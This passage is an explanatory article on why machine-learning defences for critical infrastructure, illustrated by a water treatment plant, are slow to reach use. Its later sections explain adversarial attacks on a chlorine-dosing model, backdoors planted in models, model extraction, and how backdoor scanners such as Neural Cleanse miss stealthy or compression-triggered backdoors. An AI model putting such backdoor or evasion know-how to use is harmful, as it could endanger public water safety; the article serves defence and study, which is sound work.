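# Why AI defences for critical infrastructure are hard to adopt: model access, labelled data, intrusive testing and retraining

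## What these defences are and where they have to run

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public or cut off an essential service, such as the electricity grid, the water supply, railways and hospitals. Computers now control much of the physical work in these systems. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls a physical process, from the device that opens a valve to the screens in a control room. Researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning defences for OT, most of which look for signs of an attack in a plant's network traffic or sensor readings. Others protect the machine-learning models that plants have begun to use for other tasks, such as planning repairs. Few of these defences have reached working plants.

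Most of these defences need at least one of four things: full access to a model's internals, recorded attacks with labels, tests that interfere with running equipment, or retraining at short intervals. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the plant and is responsible for its safety, often cannot provide them because the plant cannot stop and the vendor that supplied the equipment or the model does not disclose how it works. This may be part of the reason adoption is slow, but how much it explains is disputed, since operators are also short of money and specialist staff.

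### The control chain of a water works

A water works is a convenient running example because researchers have built a small one, called Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), for security experiments. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on detecting intrusions in industrial systems, describes this testbed. It has more than 50 sensors and actuators across six stages: water intake, chemical assessment and dosing, filtration, dechlorination, inorganic purification and disposal.

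One tank at the intake has a sensor that measures the water level and an inlet valve that lets more water in. A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the two. It is a small industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its control logic and updates its outputs. If the target level is two metres and the sensor reports 1.8, the PLC opens the valve, then closes it once the level reaches two metres. The US standards agency NIST calls this arrangement a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the PLC's cycle in the range of milliseconds, far too fast for a person to take part in each decision.

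Each stage of SWaT has its own PLC. The supervisory layer, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLCs. It gathers readings from every stage, displays them to control-room staff, raises alarms and sends new targets to the controllers. It gets readings less often than the PLCs do; NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre might poll field devices. A data historian stores the time-stamped readings for trend analysis, regulatory reports and maintenance planning. The business network, with its email, billing and office computers, is at the top. In a well-designed plant, a buffer zone separates the business network from everything below, and may hold a copy of the historian so that office staff can read it without connecting to the plant's systems.

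Plants once relied on isolation for much of their security. Remote maintenance, cheap networked sensors and analytics software that draws on historian data have reduced that isolation, and Vardhan and colleagues find that most documented compromises of OT now begin on the office network and move inwards. Once inside, an attacker faces few barriers. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, has no built-in authentication, so a PLC that receives a well-formed command to open the inlet valve cannot check who sent it. If the attacker also falsifies the level reading, the tank overflows while the control room screens show a normal level.

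AI can be used at almost any point in this chain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies give examples by level in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads. At the supervisory level, some models look for early signs of equipment failure, and others use historian data to predict when a pump will need repair. Large language models mostly run in the business network on exported data. These examples include both established and potential uses, so they don't show how common AI is at each level.

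### Continuous operation, old equipment and safety cases

Security specialists in an office usually put the confidentiality of data first. For OT, NIST puts safety first, then availability, then integrity, with confidentiality last. At the water works, a stranger who learns the level in the intake tank gains little, but a dosing controller that stops for a restart can leave water under-treated. NIST therefore regards any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, and rebooting, the standard office remedy, as usually unsuitable. The same priorities limit how a defence may respond to a suspected attack. Lamberts and colleagues point out that automatically blocking suspicious traffic in an industrial setting may cause more harm than the suspected attack. Most detectors therefore raise an alert and leave the decision to people.

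Equipment stays in service for a long time because replacing it costs money and interrupts production. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT, and says a whole system can last more than 20. Vardhan and colleagues give 15 to 25 years for controllers, and Lamberts and colleagues give up to 30 for industrial equipment generally. A controller that old may have no spare memory or processing power for encryption, and its vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* that research has concentrated on adding attack detection from outside because legacy devices are hard to replace and cannot perform complex security operations.

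Changes to the plant have to wait for a maintenance window, a planned period when the operator may stop or alter equipment. According to NIST, operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the operator need to test a software update thoroughly before installation, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. An office can install a patch overnight and reverse it in the morning if something breaks, but patching the dosing controller at the water works involves an agreed date, a tested fallback and probably an engineer from the vendor.

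In the most hazardous sectors, the operator also has to maintain a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Safety cases require rigorous testing, and operators expect machine-learning software to go through the same process as other software, according to an article for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, by Kelsey Collington and colleagues from the University of Glasgow, the energy company EDF and the UK's defence laboratory. But machine-learning software may not be deterministic, which makes its effects on a system hard to predict, and they report that people in the field often see this as one of the largest barriers to deployment. They think some algorithms need more scrutiny than others. A decision tree that works offline on data copied out of the plant poses a different problem from a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns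 by trial and error) that acts directly on the process.

The BCS article also describes a timing problem. A planned outage is a good time to install a detector, because upgrades made during the outage can themselves bring in malware. But a detector gets its baseline from data the plant produces during normal running.

### Two families of defence

An AI-based detector uses machine learning to spot attacks or faults in network traffic or process data. The broadest division among detectors is by what they train on (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024, *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*). Supervised detectors train on examples labelled as normal or as attack, while one-class detectors train only on normal operation and flag departures from it.

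The random forest is a typical supervised method. It consists of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the training data, which vote on the answer. In Lamberts and colleagues' illustration, the forest receives a few features of every Modbus packet, including its source, destination, length and any target value it carries. Given enough labelled examples of attack packets and ordinary ones, training finds combinations of features that separate the two, and the forest then classifies each new packet as it passes.

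A one-class detector can be much simpler. One that Wolsing and colleagues describe, called MinMax, records the lowest and highest value of each sensor during normal running and widens that range by a margin. With a margin *t*, it raises an alarm whenever a reading *x* satisfies

*x* < min − *t* or *x* > max + *t*.

If the tank level at the water works normally stays between 0.8 and 2.4 metres and the margin is 0.1, the alarm sounds below 0.7 or above 2.5. A smaller margin catches more attacks but produces more false alarms from ordinary noise. The method cannot detect an attacker who keeps every reading within its usual range.

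Invariant mining, another one-class method, catches some of those cases. An invariant is a rule that always holds in normal operation, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the tank is below its maximum level". Software can extract many such rules from a long recording of normal operation. An open valve and a full tank are each normal on their own, but together they break the rule. Lamberts and colleagues note that detectors using process data can also pick up the physical consequences of an attack whatever route the attacker took. Detectors on network traffic are better suited to noticing malicious access to a device or someone intercepting messages.

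Each type covers only part of the plant, so an operator who wants full coverage has to run several. Lenz and colleagues object that every additional detector needs its own training data and tuning, and that there is no settled way to combine the alerts. They also tried a detector based on a large language model, hoping to avoid manual tuning. Monitoring all of SWaT at once exceeded the capacity of a computing node with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. When they gave the model one subprocess at a time, it raised alerts almost constantly, except on a subprocess whose readings varied little, and they could not tell why it raised any of them. These were exploratory runs in a short discussion paper, so they don't show how a newer model or a better set-up would perform.

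Model-protecting defences, the other family, make a machine-learning model harder to fool or check it for tampering. Suppose the water works buys a model that recommends a chlorine dose from the flow, temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water. An attacker who controls one sensor might alter its readings just enough to make the model recommend too little chlorine. Someone with access to the training data might have planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer on demand.

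Adversarial training addresses the false readings. During training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each input that does the most damage, and the model then trains on the altered input with the correct answer attached. In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ],

where *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer, *δ* the attacker's change, *ε* the largest change considered and *L* the size of the error. The inner search normally follows the model's gradients, which show how its error responds to each input, and computing them requires the weights.

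Backdoor scanning looks for a small, fixed alteration to the input that pushes the model to the same output across many inputs. An alteration that is unusually small for its effect suggests that someone planted it. Most scanners also use gradients, although some only need to query the model. Formal verification, the most demanding of the three, seeks a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range, for instance that the recommended dose never falls below a set minimum when the water's cloudiness exceeds a given value. The proof depends on the exact weights, and the computation required grows quickly with model size.

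The families overlap in practice, because an AI-based detector is itself a model that an attacker may try to fool. For example, an operator could reasonably want adversarial training for the random forest that monitors its Modbus traffic.

### The four requirements

White-box access is access to a model's weights and internal computations, and sometimes also to its training data. Black-box access only allows someone to send inputs and read outputs. If a defence requires white-box access, whoever applies the defence must have that access. A vendor can have white-box access to its own model while the operator who depends on that model does not.

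Labelled attack data are recordings in which each packet or period is marked as normal or part of an attack. Wolsing and colleagues found hardly any proposals whose trained models transfer between sites, so most detectors need recordings from the plant they will protect or one very like it. The researchers add that collecting attack samples from a real system would expose, disrupt and possibly damage it. Public datasets supply little of this data. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined 83 datasets and found that only 15.7% came from real operations.

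Intrusive testing is any test that acts on equipment in service, such as by sending it commands, feeding it false readings or taking it offline. Monitoring a copy of the network traffic is not intrusive, and neither is experimenting on a separate rig. CISA advises operators to test first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. The need for intrusive testing therefore matters most for questions that operators cannot answer in the first two stages.

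Frequent retraining means fitting a model to new data more often than the plant normally accepts software changes. The usual reason for it is drift, a change in the plant or its data that makes a trained model less accurate over time. At the water works, a new source of raw water or a replacement pump could have this effect. New kinds of attack have a similar effect on a supervised detector, because it has no labelled examples of them.

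| Defence | White-box access | Labelled attack data | Intrusive testing | Frequent retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on network packets (detector) | No | Yes | Yes, if the attack examples come from the live plant | Likely, as attacks and traffic change |
| MinMax limits (detector) | No | Not for training, though it helps in choosing the margin | Not for training; measuring missed attacks on site would need it | Only when the normal range shifts |
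| Invariant mining (detector) | No | Not for training | As for MinMax | When the process or its control logic changes |
| Adversarial training (model-protecting) | Yes, usually with training data | No; the algorithm generates its own altered inputs | Possibly, before the new model goes live | At least once, and again after each model update |
| Backdoor scanning (model-protecting) | Usually | No | No; it runs on a copy | Not for the scan; a repair often involves it |
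| Formal verification (model-protecting) | Yes | No | No; it runs on a copy | No, but new weights need a new proof |

The entries describe the usual form of each method, and some variants trade one requirement for another. For detectors, a "no" under white-box access means only that they can work without access to the internals of any other model in the plant. An operator who wants to know why a purchased detector raised an alert may still need that access to the detector itself.

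### Where vendor opacity comes from

Vendor opacity means that contractual, commercial or technical barriers prevent an operator from inspecting what a vendor supplied. The first commercial barrier is trade secrecy. A trained model holds the product of the vendor's data and engineering work in a file that a competitor could run immediately. Trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so vendors have good reason to refuse customers who ask for the weights, and even more reason to refuse outside testers.

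Vendors also have reason to worry about letting others query a model, even without access to its weights. In a model extraction attack, an attacker sends chosen inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs, then uses the substitute to choose more informative inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects demonstrations against language models, financial models and components of self-driving cars. Much of this evidence concerns models offered as online services, so it shows that copying works, but not that anyone has copied an industrial vendor's model this way. The countermeasures listed in the survey include monitoring queries, slightly distorting outputs and restricting access. All of these would hinder an operator testing a model for weaknesses, since a thorough test also consists of many unusual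 queries.

Contracts can also restrict which defences an operator installs. Often only one vendor can support an OT system. NIST warns that some licences and service agreements forbid third-party security products, and that an operator can lose support by installing one without the vendor's approval. If the water works put an independent detector on its SCADA server, it could lose support from the only company able to repair the rest of the plant, and few managers would accept that for a modest improvement in security.

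Some operators may also acquire AI unintentionally. CISA reports that some OT devices now come with AI built in, which may need an internet connection to work. Unless the vendor discloses this, an operator may not know that a device makes outside connections or changes the engineers' usual procedures. CISA's voluntary guidance therefore advises operators to negotiate contracts that spell out AI features, request an inventory of software components and secure the right to switch AI functions off. The guidance shows that nine agencies consider the problem real, but it doesn't give figures on how many devices are affected or how many vendors agree to such terms.

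Even with full disclosure, reading a neural network's weights, which are only numbers, would not tell an engineer why the model recommended a particular dose. Some tools try to explain such decisions, but CISA calls it an open question whether they would be adequate for OT.

Operators also keep secrets, because process data can reveal how a plant works and where it is weak. CISA recognises that operators may not want vendors to train models on this data, and Lamberts and colleagues note that operators rarely give researchers the data samples they need. A vendor may therefore have to build a detector without the plant's data, for an operator who will not be shown how the detector works.

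### Research output and use

Despite all this, research on industrial intrusion detection has grown quickly. Lamberts and colleagues searched four literature databases in December 2022, screened 3,046 results, and kept 609 publications that each proposed an industrial intrusion detector and tested it on industrial data. Only 28 of these had appeared by the end of 2012. From 2013 the yearly number grew by an average of 40.9%, reaching 130 in 2021, the last year the review covers. Over the same period, the number of papers accepted at ten leading security conferences grew by an average of 7.2% to 25.5% a year, depending on the conference. Lamberts and colleagues were mainly concerned about the quality of the datasets and metrics used in the publications they reviewed.

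The count of 609, published in 2023, covers papers up to 2021, and more recent counts have a broader scope. Nikolova and Slavov (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity in Critical Infrastructure*, found 1,862 papers from 2015 to 2025 and tagged 233 of them as concerning water. They sorted papers by title, abstract and keywords without reading the full texts, and included subjects such as connected vehicles. *A Systematic Literature Review of Current Research Trends* (2025) covers 1,124 publications on OT security from 2018 to October 2024, including work on threats and protocols that proposes no detector, and shows a marked rise in yearly output since 2021. Neither count is an update of the 609, but both make it unlikely that interest has faded.

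There is much less evidence about their use. Wolsing and colleagues write that industrial intrusion detectors are rarely deployed, but they mention this as background and give no count. They also cite earlier work in which detectors that did well on research datasets fell short of expectations in real installations. According to the BCS article, machine-learning algorithms are beginning to appear in commercial OT security tools, and operators view them with considerable caution.

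## Four views of why adoption is slow

Researchers, government agencies, safety specialists and control-system vendors disagree about why so few of these defences reach working plants. On the redesign view, researchers have built defences with requirements that plants cannot meet. On the disclosure view, those requirements are reasonable and vendors should meet them. The caution view, the only one of the four that sees slow adoption as largely a good thing, holds that operators are right to hesitate because software whose behaviour nobody can predict should not be used near a hazardous process. On the capacity view, all of this is secondary because most operators lack the money, staff and clear lines of responsibility to run such a defence.

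### Redesign: the defences ask for too much

Wolsing and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and RWTH Aachen University, argue in detail for redesign. Their argument starts with how researchers usually test a detector: they train it on part of a public dataset that already contains attacks, test it on the rest and publish the score. An operator without recorded attacks from its own plant cannot train a detector this way, so it cannot have the one that the published score describes. In the group's experiments, two supervised detectors needed more than 40,000 malicious packets in training to score well.

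One-class detectors don't fully avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose their settings, such as the margin in MinMax. Engineers at the water works would have to guess, because they lack the recorded attacks that let researchers check each setting and choose well.

Wolsing and colleagues want papers to report a detector's best score, but also how detection improves with more training data and how much it varies with the settings. An operator could then judge before buying how much recorded data a detector needs and how much a poor setting would worsen detection. They do not want a less accurate detector to rank above a more accurate one merely because it is easier to install.

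They write that the demands for data and tuning "might be one reason" for the small number of deployments, and concede that without working alongside plant experts they cannot say how much training data or how many false alarms would be acceptable. Their experiments show that research methods do not match plant conditions, but not that this mismatch deters operators. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Katulić, Sumina and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct support from interviews with experienced industrial security experts, who thought that many security products go unused because their designers made wrong assumptions about what users need. The experts were talking about industrial security products in general, not AI-based detectors specifically.

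The Aachen group has no product to sell, but Wolsing had earlier designed MinMax, one of the two detectors that proved easiest to configure. The group has published its data and scripts, so others can check the comparison.

Redesign helps less with defences that protect the model. Adversarial training and formal verification both rely on white-box access, so a version without it would be a different and probably weaker method. A supporter of redesign could still answer that a weak check is more useful to an operator than a strong one that nobody at the plant can run.

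### Disclosure: vendors should open up

The main official source for the disclosure view is the joint guidance on AI in OT published on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies argue that the operator is responsible for the plant's safety, but the vendor knows how the model works, what data it uses and where it runs. If the vendor finds that the model can give improper advice, the operator may never hear of it. The agencies therefore urge operators to demand transparency from vendors when they buy. Vendors already have much of the missing information, so sharing it should be easier than inventing new defences that work without it.

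The contract terms that the agencies suggest provide much less than white-box access, and the agencies would accept proof that the vendor has carried out security audits. Some researchers who study AI auditing go further and argue that an outside auditor needs to examine the weights, because a model can behave well on every query the auditor sends and still contain a flaw. Their argument concerns AI systems in general, and they did not develop it for plants that must run continuously.

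Because the guidance is voluntary, its effect depends on purchasing power. If enough operators ask for the same terms, vendors have a reason to offer them. This should work best for a large electricity company choosing among several suppliers, and worst for a waterworks whose equipment only one company can support, since that company can refuse.

That weakness is the main argument for using law as well as contracts. Katulić and colleagues want European governments to use NIS2, an EU directive that sets security duties for essential services, to require security specifications in tenders and contracts for control systems. The rule would also apply to operators who would never think to ask for such specifications. It would not by itself give anyone the right to inspect a model, and a vendor could meet a badly written specification without revealing anything useful.

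Six named companies and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the guidance. BP is the only operator among the six. The other five, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. These five stand to gain from advice that encourages operators to monitor AI systems, although the demands for transparency would apply to their products too. None of the six is a major maker of PLCs, and the agencies worry most about the AI that such companies build into their products. The agencies do not say what each contributor supplied, so readers cannot trace any company's influence on the text.

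### Caution: unpredictable software does not belong near a hazard

A safety case has to show what a system will do in every condition that matters. Engineers can list and test those conditions for a relief valve or a short piece of control logic. A trained model usually has far too many possible inputs to test this way, and there is no guarantee that it will treat an untested input like the tested ones it resembles. The safety case therefore can't show how the model will behave in the conditions that a rare fault or a deliberate attack would create.

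The BCS article attributes the difficulty to software that may not be deterministic, but randomness is only part of the problem. Once trained, a random forest always gives the same answer for the same packet, but engineers still lack confidence in its answers for packets that nobody has tried.

A similar clash appears in regulation. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that infrastructure rules tend to require that a system will or will not do something, whereas a model's output is probabilistic. It concludes that operators need to move from a culture of compliance to one of risk management. Safety engineers already work with probabilities, such as the chance that a valve fails when the plant needs it, but they can estimate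 that chance from long records of similar valves. No comparable record exists for a new model facing an attacker who chooses its inputs.

Even a detector that only raises alerts can do harm. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can distract control-room staff and lead to unnecessary shutdowns. Many plants would also struggle to run manually if a software failure stopped their automation. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (reported in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

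The BCS paper calls this caution "not misplaced" but does not conclude that operators should refuse AI defences. It says that caution often blocks progress because the challenges seem too great, and it predicts that some increase in automation will be inevitable. It recommends dividing a system into separate tasks, judging each on its own, and starting with pilots where a failure would do little damage. Staff and regulators could then build trust from evidence.

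Whether caution explains slow adoption is a separate question from whether it is wise. Before the workshop, Crichton and colleagues at CSET reviewed government reports and academic literature on AI in finance, energy and water. They found no explicit example of generative AI in OT and fairly limited use of older methods, partly because operators feared causing errors. These findings support the caution view for mid-2024, but only weakly, because many of the reports did not specify what type of AI they meant and the government sources on water were out of date.

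There is also evidence against this view. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are adding security monitoring to their plants. If he is right, some operators accept AI for efficiency but hold back on security, so distrust of unpredictable software cannot be their only reason. However, Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security monitoring, so he has an interest in stressing that gap. Much of the new AI may also run on business networks, where a safety engineer would have little objection to it.

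### Capacity: most operators could not run the defences anyway

Attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should never have been connected to the internet. Some had default passwords or none, and operators had not separated them from the rest of the network. Fixing these faults does not require machine learning. On the capacity view, an operator who has not managed to change a default password will not run an AI-based detector, no matter how well its designers understood plants or how much its vendor disclosed.

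Much of the reasoning behind this view comes from the CSET workshop held in June 2024. Participants came from the US government, industry, universities and think tanks, including representatives of the communications, IT, water, energy and finance sectors. They repeatedly raised the difference between large and small providers. A small utility cannot match the salaries that AI and security specialists earn elsewhere. Its equipment may be so old or so heavily customised that it produces little digital data, and converting that data for a model costs money. Small providers also have little say in writing industry standards, so meeting those standards can require resources they lack.

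Large organisations have trouble deciding who is responsible for AI risk. One participant described it as a "hot potato" passed around among senior executives. According to Crichton and colleagues, AI risk overlaps with the duties of the chiefs of information security, technology, information and data. The most common solution was to share the responsibility or add it to the job of an existing officer, usually the chief data officer. In a plant with an AI defence, unclear responsibility matters whenever someone has to approve a change or accept the risk of a missed attack.

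System integrators, the companies that build and maintain control systems for operators, describe similar conditions. Those that Katulić and colleagues interviewed in Croatia said that most of the systems they work on have few or no technical protections, and that contracts typically don't define security duties.

Supporters of this view may still support AI-based defences. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations to the US Congress and administration, covering basic security, resilience and help for operators to use AI in defence. In August more than 100 technology, security and finance companies had signed an open letter asking governments, AI developers and security vendors to give operators wider access to defensive AI. In IANS's response, *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), the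 advisory firm's own experts thought that turning such tools into working protection, through trained staff, partnerships and stronger basic security, was harder than widening access.

A defence's requirements help determine how much capacity an operator needs, which makes it hard to call them secondary, as the capacity view does. A detector that needs monthly retraining takes far more skilled time than MinMax, and a vendor that shares its test results saves the operator from repeating the tests. Better design and more disclosure could therefore let operators adopt some defences without larger budgets.

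### Mixed positions and commercial interests

Most of these people and organisations hold more than one view, and CISA appears under three. In the joint guidance, the agencies call for disclosure but also advise considerable caution. In its announcement of the guidance, the NSA (2025) advised operators to bring AI into OT only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. According to Water Online's *From Compliance To Resilience*, CISA has also repeatedly warned that water systems often lack the resources and technical capacity for rigorous security. These positions are consistent but hard to act on together, because a small utility without specialist staff would struggle to negotiate the contract terms that the agencies recommend.

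The BCS paper shares some of the concerns of the redesign and capacity views. It points out that OT security is often an extra duty for employees who already have a full workload. A new detector adds to their work, even though its sellers may promise to save time. The paper also criticises existing security tools for making simple facts hard to find, such as when antivirus software was last updated.

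Katulić and colleagues likewise call for both clearer contracts and products that are easier to use and compatible with old equipment. The integrators they interviewed blamed operators more than equipment suppliers for poor security. Integrators are not neutral on this point, because unclear contracts leave open how much of the responsibility is theirs.

John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, makes the redesign complaint about policymakers. In comments published by The IT Nerd, he calls the OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations excellent advice that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago. He argues that people often write security guidelines without understanding old plants, where staff may be unable to replace a system or even isolate it without disrupting service. His criticism would also apply to academic research and to some of the advice offered under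 the disclosure and capacity views.

Commercial interests are easiest to see behind the view that adoption is slow because staff and money are short. Microsoft, which sells AI security as a service, paid for the CSET workshop, and the resulting report suggests that such services could help small providers. The report states that the views are the authors' own. The OT Cyber Coalition is an industry group, and government support for AI-based defences in plants would create business for security vendors. The shortage of staff and money is still real, but these interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, particularly on how much new spending would achieve.

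### Five questions that divide the views

The views lead to different answers on five practical questions. None of their supporters has addressed all five directly, so several entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Redesign | Disclosure | Caution | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a defence need to see inside the model? | Often not, if researchers design for black-box access | Yes for the most thorough checks, which vendors can run or permit | Access helps, but does not make a model predictable | Few operators could use the access if they had it |
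| Can a detector work without labelled attacks? | Yes, if it needs little tuning | More easily if vendors disclose how they trained and tested it | Perhaps, but nobody can then show how many attacks it misses | Labels matter less than having staff to follow up alerts |
| Can a defence be tested on a plant that cannot stop? | Yes, if researchers design it for passive tests | Largely, if vendors share their own test results | Only in part, and untested functions should stay away from hazards | Yes, for operators who can afford a test rig |
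| How often must a model be retrained, and who approves the change? | Rarely, if the method is robust; the operator can use normal maintenance windows | As often as the vendor finds necessary, with notice to the operator and its consent | As rarely as possible, with a new safety review each time | Often nobody has the time or authority to decide |
| Does keeping AI away from the controls remove the difficulty? | In part; a separate detector still needs data and tuning | In part; operators still need to know what AI is inside their equipment | Mostly, though false alarms can still mislead staff | No; a separate system still needs money and people |

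The views also imply different patterns of adoption. If poor design is the main obstacle, detectors that need no attack data and little tuning should spread much faster than others. If secrecy is the main obstacle, most of the model-protecting defences in use should be ones that vendors apply to their own models. If caution is the main obstacle, adoption should be lower for software closer to a hazardous process, whatever the operator's budget.

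If the capacity view is right, adoption will follow budgets and staffing, and answers to the five questions will make little difference to small operators. Nuclear power stations would be a useful test of this view against the caution view, because their operators tend to have specialist staff and substantial budgets but also face some of the most serious hazards. If these operators use the defences widely, money and staff probably matter more than caution, but if they don't, funding alone is unlikely to persuade other operators of hazardous plants.

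## Does a defence need to see inside the model?

Suppose the water works has bought its dosing model as a sealed device that takes in sensor readings and recommends a chlorine dose, and nobody at the plant can access the weights. Engineers can still learn a good deal by sending it readings and recording the doses it recommends, and they may well find a fault this way. But they need white-box access, or a vendor willing to do the work, to repair the model or prove that it has no fault. If the vendor planted a backdoor, even inspecting the weights may not reveal it.

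This is consistent with both the redesign view and the disclosure view. Researchers can build useful checks that work from outside the model, but no redesign would let an operator change weights it can't access.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its standard form, the min-max objective shown earlier, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Gradients enter it twice. The inner search begins near a real reading and repeats the step

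*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Π( *x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *α* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*(*θ*, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*)) ).

The gradient ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L* shows, for each sensor, whether a higher or lower reading would increase the error *L*, given the weights *θ* and the right answer *y*. The step size is *α*, and Π returns the result to the permitted range. If the gradients for flow, temperature and cloudiness are +0.3, −0.1 and +1.8, the search raises flow and cloudiness and lowers temperature, all by the same amount, because it uses only the signs of the gradients. The outer step then uses the altered reading to compute a second gradient, with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training repeats this over the whole dataset.

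On images of handwritten digits, the resulting network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46%, rising to 64% when the attacker could not see the network. Robust networks also had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, which is awkward for a controller with little spare memory. These results do not guarantee that a network will withstand other attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that tests of such a model can show only that a particular attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind.

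With a sealed device, the operator can imitate the inner search by changing each sensor reading slightly in turn and noting how the dose changes. A model with 12 sensors needs only 13 queries per step. The operator cannot carry out the outer step, because it requires changing the model's weights. If the operator found that a small error in the cloudiness reading halves the dose, they could only report this to the vendor or guard against it elsewhere in the plant.

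The obstacle disappears when the operator owns the model. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthi and colleagues in which retraining on altered examples made supervised intrusion detectors for industrial systems harder to fool.

### Backdoor scanning

The scanner Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger that an attacker would use. For each possible answer *c*, the scanner searches for a mask *m*, which selects the parts of the input to overwrite, and a pattern *p* to write there. It minimises the average of

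CE( *f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*), *c* ) + *λ*·‖*m*‖<sub>1</sub>.

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the model *f* answers *c*. The second keeps the mask small. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) sets *λ* to 0.02, adds a minor term that smooths the mask, and takes up to 300 gradient steps for each answer.

An outlier test then checks whether one mask is unusually small. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the scanner finds the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. The anomaly index is

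|smallest − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

Suppose the dosing model chooses among seven dose bands and the masks have sizes 8, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43. The median is 40 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 2. The index multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 to get 2.97, so the mask of size 8 has an index of 32 / 2.97, or about 10.8. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the usual threshold is 2, so the scanner flags the band with that mask.

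This test cannot work on a detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack". Two outputs give only two mask sizes, which always lie equally far from their median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the model contains. Anyone scanning such a detector has to compare it with other models instead.

White-box access does not make the scan reliable either. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the scanner found near-perfect triggers for some answers that had no backdoor. One of these triggers looked like an aeroplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable answer. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a simple planted patch. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* studies backdoors that emerge when someone compresses a model to fit a smaller device. There, the scanner scored above 0.7 in only 7 of 36 attack settings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also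 failed to identify the attacker's target. These results matter for plants because a model has to be small to run on a PLC.

An operator with a sealed device has to estimate each gradient by querying the device. With 12 sensors, the mask and pattern contain 24 numbers, so each step needs 25 queries per example. With 100 examples, 300 steps and seven dose bands, the scan takes 5.25 million queries. A software copy answering 1,000 queries a second would finish in about an hour and a half. A physical device that accepts one set of readings a second would take two months. The operator would also need a spare device for the scan, because nobody should feed invented readings to the one that doses the water.

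### Formal verification

A verification tool needs the network file, a property and a time limit. The property describes a forbidden case, such as "cloudiness is above 5 units and the dose is below the minimum". The tool proves that no input produces that case, finds one that does, or runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a contest that eleven teams entered. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

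The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. In a toy example of how they work together, a network takes the scaled cloudiness *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −*x*). The recommended dose is 2 − *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>, and the operator wants proof that it never falls below 0.5.

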